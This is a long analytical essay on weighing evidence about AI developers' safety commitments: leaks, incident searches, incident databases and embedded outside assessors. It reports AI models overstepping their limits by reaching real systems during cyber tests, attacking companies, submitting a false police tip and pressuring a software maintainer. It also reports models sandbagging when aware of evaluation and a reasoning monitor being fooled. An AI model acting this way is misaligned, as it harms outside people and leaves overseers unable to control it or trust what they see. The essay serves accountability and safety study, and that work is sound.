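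Lawsuits can also force companies to produce records, some of which become public as exhibits. On the day the FTC issued its document demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A complaint is an accusation, and plaintiffs select the most damaging passages to quote. Judging whether a quoted sentence is typical requires the full documents and the company's response.

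### Why leaks cannot show how common a gap is

One document can refute a specific claim. If a company states that every employee is free to criticize it after leaving, a single genuine contract that forbids such criticism proves this false, even if the leaker wanted revenge or the company kept its other promises. A vague claim is harder to refute, because the company can usually find an interpretation that fits the document.

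Readers also need to know whether a document was in force. A draft may contain a proposal that managers later rejected, and an old policy may have expired. The list of approvals in Meta's standards was therefore almost as important as the passages about children. OpenAI's exit papers had signatures and dates, which made them hard to dismiss as drafts.

Leaks are poor evidence of how often companies break their promises, because a broken promise is far more likely to leak than a kept one. Employees have little reason to risk their jobs to tell a journalist that a safety test took place on schedule. Suppose that companies have made 200 private commitments and broken 20 of them. If 30% of the broken commitments come to light but only 1% of the kept ones do, outsiders will hear of six broken commitments and about two kept ones. About three-quarters of the commitments they know about will have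 been broken, compared with 10% of all the commitments made.

The number of exposed failures is no better a guide to how many commitments companies break. Six exposed failures could mean that companies broke 20 commitments and 30% became known, or that they broke 120 and 5% did. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what share of failures becomes public.

That share also differs between companies. Strict confidentiality agreements, checks on employees' phones and well-publicized dismissals make leaks less likely. Meta's legal action against the author of *Careless People* may have a similar effect. A company may have few leaks because it has little to hide or because its staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI features in most of the cases above, but this does not show that it keeps its promises less often than its competitors. It has made unusually specific public commitments, journalists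 follow it closely, and several of its former employees have been willing to talk.

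## Incident records from model testing and internal use

A leak depends on an insider who knows that something went wrong. Developers can also find failures that nobody noticed at the time by searching stored transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its transcripts and found that it had been wrong for months about one of its safeguards.

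### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic measures how well its models can carry out cyberattacks by hiding a piece of data on a simulated network and asking the model to break in and retrieve it. It runs these tests without the filters that protect its public products, to see what the underlying model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach real computers, but the model could reach them in some tests built by Irregular, the security company that also tested OpenAI's models.

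The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | A Claude model reaches real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| From April | Three more incidents occur, also unnoticed |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face |
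| July 23 | Anthropic begins searching its transcripts and stops all its cyber tests |
| July 24 | It has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies Irregular and the affected organizations, but reaches only two of the three |
| July 30 | It publishes its first report |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| September 9 | It discloses that incident and revises its explanation of the others |

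In every affected test, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic said that neither company had known the connection was open and blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the incident with the most serious impact, a model got into a real company's database of several hundred rows.

Anthropic's staff almost certainly believed the instructions. They were running models without the usual filters, which would have been reckless if they had known about the internet connection, and the false statement also spoiled the tests. If a questionnaire in June had asked whether Anthropic isolated its cyber tests from the internet, an honest employee could have answered "yes". Neither anonymity nor clearer wording would have corrected that answer, because the employee was not hiding anything and understood the question.

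Nobody had checked the mistaken belief that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It lacked other layers, including a process for verifying that an environment was sealed. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

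Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. The four incidents involved seven test runs. If reviewers had examined a random 1% of all transcripts, the chance of even one of the seven being in the sample would have been

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 7%

With a 10% sample it would have been about 52%, and a reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording is still correct if the setup is wrong, whereas someone has to check that the second is true.

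Anthropic's bioweapon filters had a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had to correct an earlier risk report in a later one because of the missing filters. The article also describes contractors who used a flaw to get unauthorized access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks. Reporting only the 90-minute containment would be accurate, but it would make a company seem much more vigilant than reporting both figures.

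### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, but an AI agent chose where to look and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them about seven months after the January incident, and only because it was gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

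Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search works well. A search with a 70% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

Some failures are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents from the July report. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, missed one incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that as true.

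Anthropic had made much the same mistake. In its July report, the company said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Further experiments suggested that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic attributed the early error partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. If it had waited until September, its first report would have been more accurate, but the public would have learned of the incidents six weeks later.

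### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or access token, and worked around other technical limits. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

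On July 18, an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

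Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission, and Landymore's (2026) *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* reports that the police complained the company had left them uninformed for months. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to report it. Slow discovery would suggest weak monitoring, while slow reporting would suggest that the company knew and waited. For the three incidents it found in July, Anthropic took up to three months to discover what had happened, but only three days to start notifying the organizations.

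The police records confirm that the tip existed and support the claim that it did little harm, though this was because of the website's spam filter. Most of the other October cases are harder to check because Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own judgment of how serious the cases were.

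The September search ruled out only further incidents as severe as the first four, so the October cases are consistent with it. But it would have been wrong to take the September result to mean "no other incidents." *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

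The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month, while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, explains that the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. During one such test, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

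The activity ran from July 25 to 28, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). AISI noticed it on July 28 because of "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It started an investigation within an hour and published the findings a week later. That hour, like Anthropic's 90 minutes, is counted from detection, when the activity had already gone on for up to three days. Three days is still far less than the months Anthropic needed. AISI may have been more alert than usual because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week earlier.

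Cyber Daily quotes AISI as finding unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of 43 runs of Mythos 5. The two counts are consistent if the OpenAI model accounts for the tenth run. The failure rate then depends on which models are counted. It is about 8% for all the models, 21% for Mythos 5, and about 1% for the others combined.

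Both organizations had something to lose, but neither put all the blame on the other. AISI had designed the test, so it was reporting its own failure as well as the models' behavior. According to Out-Law, its technical report listed possible contributing factors, including that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic pointed out that AISI had enabled internet access and disabled safeguards, but also investigated what was wrong with its own model.

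AISI and Anthropic describe the consequences slightly differently. AISI (2026) wrote in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that it had "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, because the model's attack failed but the model had put pressure on a real software maintainer. AISI had been more careful in its August report, writing that there was no harm "to the best of our knowledge".

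They also disagree about why newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated as the competing explanations. If newer models behave well mainly when they recognize a test, test records will show more improvement than there is in ordinary use.

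AISI can record incidents only with models it tests. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. AISI therefore could not have found a problem with that model before its release.

### How incident databases count

Incident databases collect cases like these so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news articles, and the database's editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Developers' disclosures and legal filings, such as a complaint by someone who says a chatbot harmed them, usually enter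 these collections through the press. Laws such as SB 53 require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but those reports may stay confidential.

Anyone compiling a database of incidents has to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because it treated four attacks on the same company as one incident. AISI described 10 runs and 19 actions as a single incident. Anthropic's tests therefore look four times as bad as AISI's by number of incidents, but slightly better by number of runs involved. Neither comparison adjusts for the total number of runs, which was more than 141,000 at Anthropic and 122 at AISI.

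Databases also need a rule for near misses. In August, Anthropic reported that models had used faults in its internal test environments without compromising any outside system. Whether a database should include those cases, or a false tip that a spam filter caught, depends on how it defines harm.

The larger difficulty is that an incident count depends on both how often a developer fails and how hard anyone looks for failures. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 40 and detects 10%. If both report everything they find, the first would report 8 incidents and the second 4.

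| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 8 | 4 |

The careful developer appears in the database twice as often, although it had a quarter as many incidents. In general, if *N* is the number of incidents, *d* the share that a developer detects and *r* the share of those that it reports, the public count is

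*N* × *d* × *r*

As with leaks, outsiders see only the result, not the shares behind it, and here even the developer may not know *d*.

The count can also rise as a developer becomes safer. If the careless developer halves its incidents to 20 and raises its detection rate to 50%, its reports will increase from four to 10, and its public record will then look worse than the careful developer's.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers can also dismiss accurate warnings from an incident monitor, which would lower *d* even if the software worked well.

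The victims in these cases did not provide an independent count. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police had not noticed the tip. A database built from news coverage would have contained none of these incidents until Anthropic disclosed them. Sorted by publication date, it would show a sudden rise in failures in the summer and fall of 2026, though the first incident happened in January and much of the rise came from developers starting to look for incidents.

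### The cost of disclosure

A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will usually get worse press than one that doesn't. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew on the company's own announcement, and so did much of the coverage of the Philadelphia tip. The developers that disclosed incidents in July also became subjects of the Federal Trade Commission's investigation. A company that had never searched its transcripts could truthfully have said it knew of no such incidents.

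Penalties can make this worse if they depend on what a company knows. A fine for failing to report a known incident encourages reporting, but it may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A fine for the incident itself makes disclosure expensive. Regulators still have reason to pursue incidents that companies admit, since the organizations whose systems Claude entered had a strong claim to an explanation. But a penalty that is the same whether a company confesses or gets caught does little to encourage confession.

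Much of the benefit of disclosure also goes to others. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Otherwise, Anthropic might not have found its open connections for months, and more outside organizations could have been affected. The disclosure embarrassed OpenAI but helped its competitor and outsiders with vulnerable systems. Even well-meaning companies therefore probably disclose less than would be best for everyone.

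Developers also face pressure to disclose incidents. Once Anthropic had notified three organizations and Irregular, any of them could have told a journalist, so staying silent was risky. Employees might also have objected. OpenAI had already made a disclosure, so a second one was less shocking and could even look responsible by comparison.

### Why damaging admissions deserve more trust

Social desirability bias can rarely explain an admission of failure, since few companies would falsely report that they had accidentally attacked strangers. American courts use similar reasoning when they accept some secondhand statements that could have harmed the speaker legally or financially, because a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

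Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have had a serious incident. Twenty of them admit it, and one of the other 50 reports an incident by mistake. Then 20 of the 21 admissions, or 95%, are true, but 30 of the 79 developers that report nothing, or 38%, have had an incident. As in the earlier survey example, the embarrassing answer is more reliable than the favorable one.

A developer's admission of a failure is better evidence that the failure happened than that there were no others, so the number of failures a developer admits is best treated as a minimum. Anthropic's July report, for example, was right about three incidents but missed a fourth.

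The same document can also contain reassuring claims, which deserve no extra trust. In July, Anthropic reported that its most recent model had stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was real, and listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". When the company later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome might have been lucky. The damaging parts of the July report were incomplete but otherwise held up, while the reassuring parts about the models' beliefs and the latest model's restraint did not. Anthropic itself corrected the reassuring parts, and its corrections are fairly credible because they made the company look worse.

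Some admissions harm a developer's interests less than they seem to. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. That seems unlikely to explain the admission about Irregular's environment, because leaving a connection open and failing to notice for months doesn't make a model look powerful. The suspicion is more reasonable for the parts that describe what the models managed to do. Anthropic also cited the incidents in support of coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, a policy it already favored. A reader can allow for that motive and still accept the dates, the number of runs and the absence of checks, because the company would have preferred all of them to be different.

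## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Anthropic found its January incident, which its own search had missed, while gathering material requested by METR, an outside organization. Assessors who can examine a company's models and records directly should find more. Four companies gave METR some access of this kind in early 2026, and in November OpenAI agreed to host four organizations. In both cases the companies kept some control over what the assessors could see and publish, which affects how far readers can rely on the results.

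### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving.

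METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published a single report covering them all in May. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop.

Most earlier outside tests examined a single model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed each company over a set period, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. Assessing companies over a period suits the risk better because a model that is never released can still do damage inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend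 on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model.

Apollo Research also argues that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. In September 2025, it had found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly aware of being evaluated and was deliberately underperforming. Apollo hopes to do embedded work itself, which gives it an interest in making these arguments but doesn't affect whether they are sound.

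### METR's tests and the companies' statements

METR based its conclusions partly on its own tests and partly on what the companies told it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for each part of the assessment, so readers can tell the two apart.

| Question | Tests and experiments | Information from the companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks | How the companies used agents internally |
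| Would they attempt harmful actions? | Cheating in METR's tasks and evaluations | Incidents reported privately to METR, and the companies' own red teaming |
| Could the attempts succeed? | Four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on misleading reasoning | How the models were built and trained, and how the companies monitored them |

METR also used public sources, such as system cards. Its evidence on capabilities is the most independent, because METR could give the models tasks and see the results. Its evidence on harmful behavior depends more on the companies. METR probably learned of failures from the private incident reports that no outsider would otherwise have heard of, but a company could report only the incidents it had noticed, and METR could not easily tell how many the company had missed.

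METR judged that monitoring the models by reading their reasoning was likely to work. It could test part of the basis for this judgment by measuring how well the models performed without written reasoning, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An outsider would need extensive training records to check such a statement, and the employee who made it might not know what every team had done.

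In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior, and found weaknesses in it. This is the strongest example of what inside access can add, because Anthropic's documents could show that the monitors existed, but finding out how well they worked required testing them.

An Anthropic employee had proposed that exercise separately from the pilot, and METR mentions no equivalent at the other three companies. Readers know about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors because Anthropic let somebody look for them, and the other companies' monitors may be better or worse.

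### How the companies could influence METR's report

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. OpenAI's approval rule for pre-release results resembles those earlier arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said evaluators could freely publish tests they ran on a released model, but that it had the final say over what went into its system cards.

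For the 2026 pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before it planned to publish. It told them this was a courtesy and not a request for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies had more influence at earlier stages. Any of them could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether others joined and left. If six companies had taken part and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, the public report might look much as it does now. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the option to withdraw could create the same nonresponse bias as in a survey, with the added problem that a company could see how its assessment was going before deciding whether to stay.

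Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. According to the report's opening statement, no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. This is more helpful than unexplained redactions, because METR had seen what was missing. But METR also says that the redactions removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and readers have to trust its view that these details mattered little.

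METR admits its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot. This was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

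Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution if METR treated flattering claims the same way, but it biases the report in the companies' favor if METR kept flattering claims with equally weak support. METR does not discuss this, and outsiders can't check it without the private reports. The public report also doesn't compare the companies, so a customer or regulator can't learn from it which one has the weakest safeguards.

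A reader commenting under METR's summary described the underlying problem: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring of 2026, but it may have become less true after the summer's incidents, when the companies had more reason to want an outsider to vouch for them.

### From Altman's pledge to OpenAI's agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers host outside evaluators. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do likewise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports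 that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for this work, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether the team followed the conditions in it, which goes well beyond confirming that a policy exists. Under the principles, a company gets time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and it can request redactions.

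On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Some of the assessors will examine checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

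| Assessor | People and time | Main access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
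| METR | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | On-site staff for six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

The four assignments differ as much as their terms do. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and may find failures the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire's work is the closest of the four to a service for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks a lot like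 contract work, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions outside assessors work under. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about such models. The public will therefore learn least about the models that other outsiders can't test. METR's pilot was more open about internal use, because its public conclusions covered agents running inside the companies. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could act on problems that aren't made public.

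Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard whose full title, according to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare their access without relying on terms such as "embedded" or "deep".

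The November terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. An employee curious about a failed test can usually search old messages or ask a colleague, but these assessors mostly can't.

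Mowshowitz welcomed the program and considered the partners credible, but judged that it did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore still keep the pledge, but the current program does not give assessors employee-level access.

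### Publishing what employees say

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its evaluators can publish what they learn from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that OpenAI skipped a review before starting a training run. Apollo could publish this if dated records showed that the review had not taken place, or if OpenAI confirmed it in a formal attestation. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and that this had weakened some of Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but they might not know that it concerned a skipped review.

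The rule has advantages. An engineer may misremember or repeat a rumor from another team, and a published accusation can be hard to correct. A formal attestation also commits the company to a precise statement that a regulator or a court can later check against the company's files. But an attestation is still a self-report, even when it appears in an outside assessor's report.

It also lets OpenAI choose which statements to confirm. Suppose employees make 20 statements that Apollo wants to publish, 10 favorable to the company and 10 unfavorable, and Apollo can prove half of each group from records. If OpenAI attests to all five of the remaining favorable statements but only one of the five remaining unfavorable ones, Apollo can publish 10 favorable statements and six unfavorable ones, even though employees made equal numbers of each. Apollo's right to disclose refusals matters here because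 it lets readers see that OpenAI declined to confirm four statements.

OpenAI also restricts discussions with Apollo to approved employees. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. Employees can't use this route to raise a concern in confidence, and the recent dismissals probably make them even more cautious.

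OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control these conversations, because its employees know trade secrets and details that could help attackers. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But assessors may not know whom to ask for. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", and the person who knows about a blind spot may work on a team that nobody thought to include. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, an auditor who has a million documents but nobody to explain them can get no more done than an auditor who has no documents.

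### Apollo's complaint about its scope

The agreement between Apollo and OpenAI ran into trouble within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described work across training, evaluations and internal deployment. OpenAI had set out four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors.
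2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

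The two accounts are partly compatible. Chen referred to "initial access", so OpenAI may have planned to start with a small part of one training run and add more later. In November it had promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first of two stages, without giving quantities. But Meinke complained about the full scope, and Chen's reply, as reported, does not specify that scope. The published announcements don't resolve the disagreement. Nightingale's researchers agreed with Apollo, judging the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before this dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

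If Meinke's description is right, the narrow scope would leave most of the four claims untested. Evidence from one part of one model's training could help test the first claim, but only for that part. It could reveal almost nothing about the third, which covers everything OpenAI's models have done in internal use.

That third claim would be difficult to support even with generous access. If an assessor reads *n* randomly chosen records and finds no attempt at subversion, the highest rate that still fits the result, with 95% confidence, is about

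3 / *n*

An assessor who read 30,000 records and found nothing could rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI had 10 million such records, they could still contain up to about 1,000 attempts. This assumes that the assessor would recognize every attempt and that the 30,000 records are a random sample of all internal use. If the company chooses the records, the result can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest.

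An assessor given a narrow scope can limit its conclusion to match. "We found no subversion in this part of this training run" could be accurate and useful, but the company or a journalist could later shorten it misleadingly to "Apollo found no subversion at OpenAI". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

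The public knows about the dispute because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned of the narrow scope only from the final report, or not at all. Still, Chen's reaction suggests that using this right can strain the relationship that the rest of Apollo's access depends on. Delay also favors OpenAI, because if the four months have already started, each month of negotiation uses up a quarter of the assessment.

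### Who chooses the assessors

OpenAI chose all four organizations, and it has to approve the individual Transluce employees who will work in its offices. It can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks, but a company with this power could also exclude a persistent investigator. Even if it never does, assessors who want another invitation have a reason to be agreeable, and experiments in other industries suggest that such incentives affect what auditors report.

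Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal could indicate independence, but a company its client has considered buying is an awkward choice as an impartial judge of that client. This matters less if readers treat Goodfire's work as technical help, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

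Working inside a company can also make assessors reluctant to criticize it. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were commenting on Amodei's proposal, but the same concern applies at OpenAI. A short assignment, such as six weeks, probably reduces this risk but gives assessors less time to learn how the company and its systems work.

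Models may also behave differently with people who work at AI companies. In an experiment reported in August, Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The differences were small on average, but they suggest that assessors should also test models while appearing to be ordinary users. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized who is asking, which makes the effect harder to spot.

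The number of qualified people also limits the choice of assessors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit a role they don't understand. Few organizations could supply such a team, and METR and Apollo already work with several of the same developers. If every frontier company relies on the same few assessors, a mistake in the assessors' methods could affect the evidence about all the companies.

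### The White House accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord's four commitments originally had no dates. After the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published five deadlines on December 3, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

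| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

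The accord covers companies that have avoided other forms of scrutiny. xAI did not return the 2026 AI Safety Index questionnaire and was not part of METR's pilot, but its parent company has now agreed to hire an auditor. The deadlines are also easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because anyone can see whether a company has named its auditor and published its timeline by December 31.

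Checking the quality of the audit will be much harder. The accord is voluntary, and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, months before the auditor examines anything. The five published deadlines also don't include criteria for independence, a minimum level of access or a requirement to publish the results. An accounting firm that reads a company's policies and a technical team that tests its unreleased models could both qualify as external auditors. The Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 will at least prohibit auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other.

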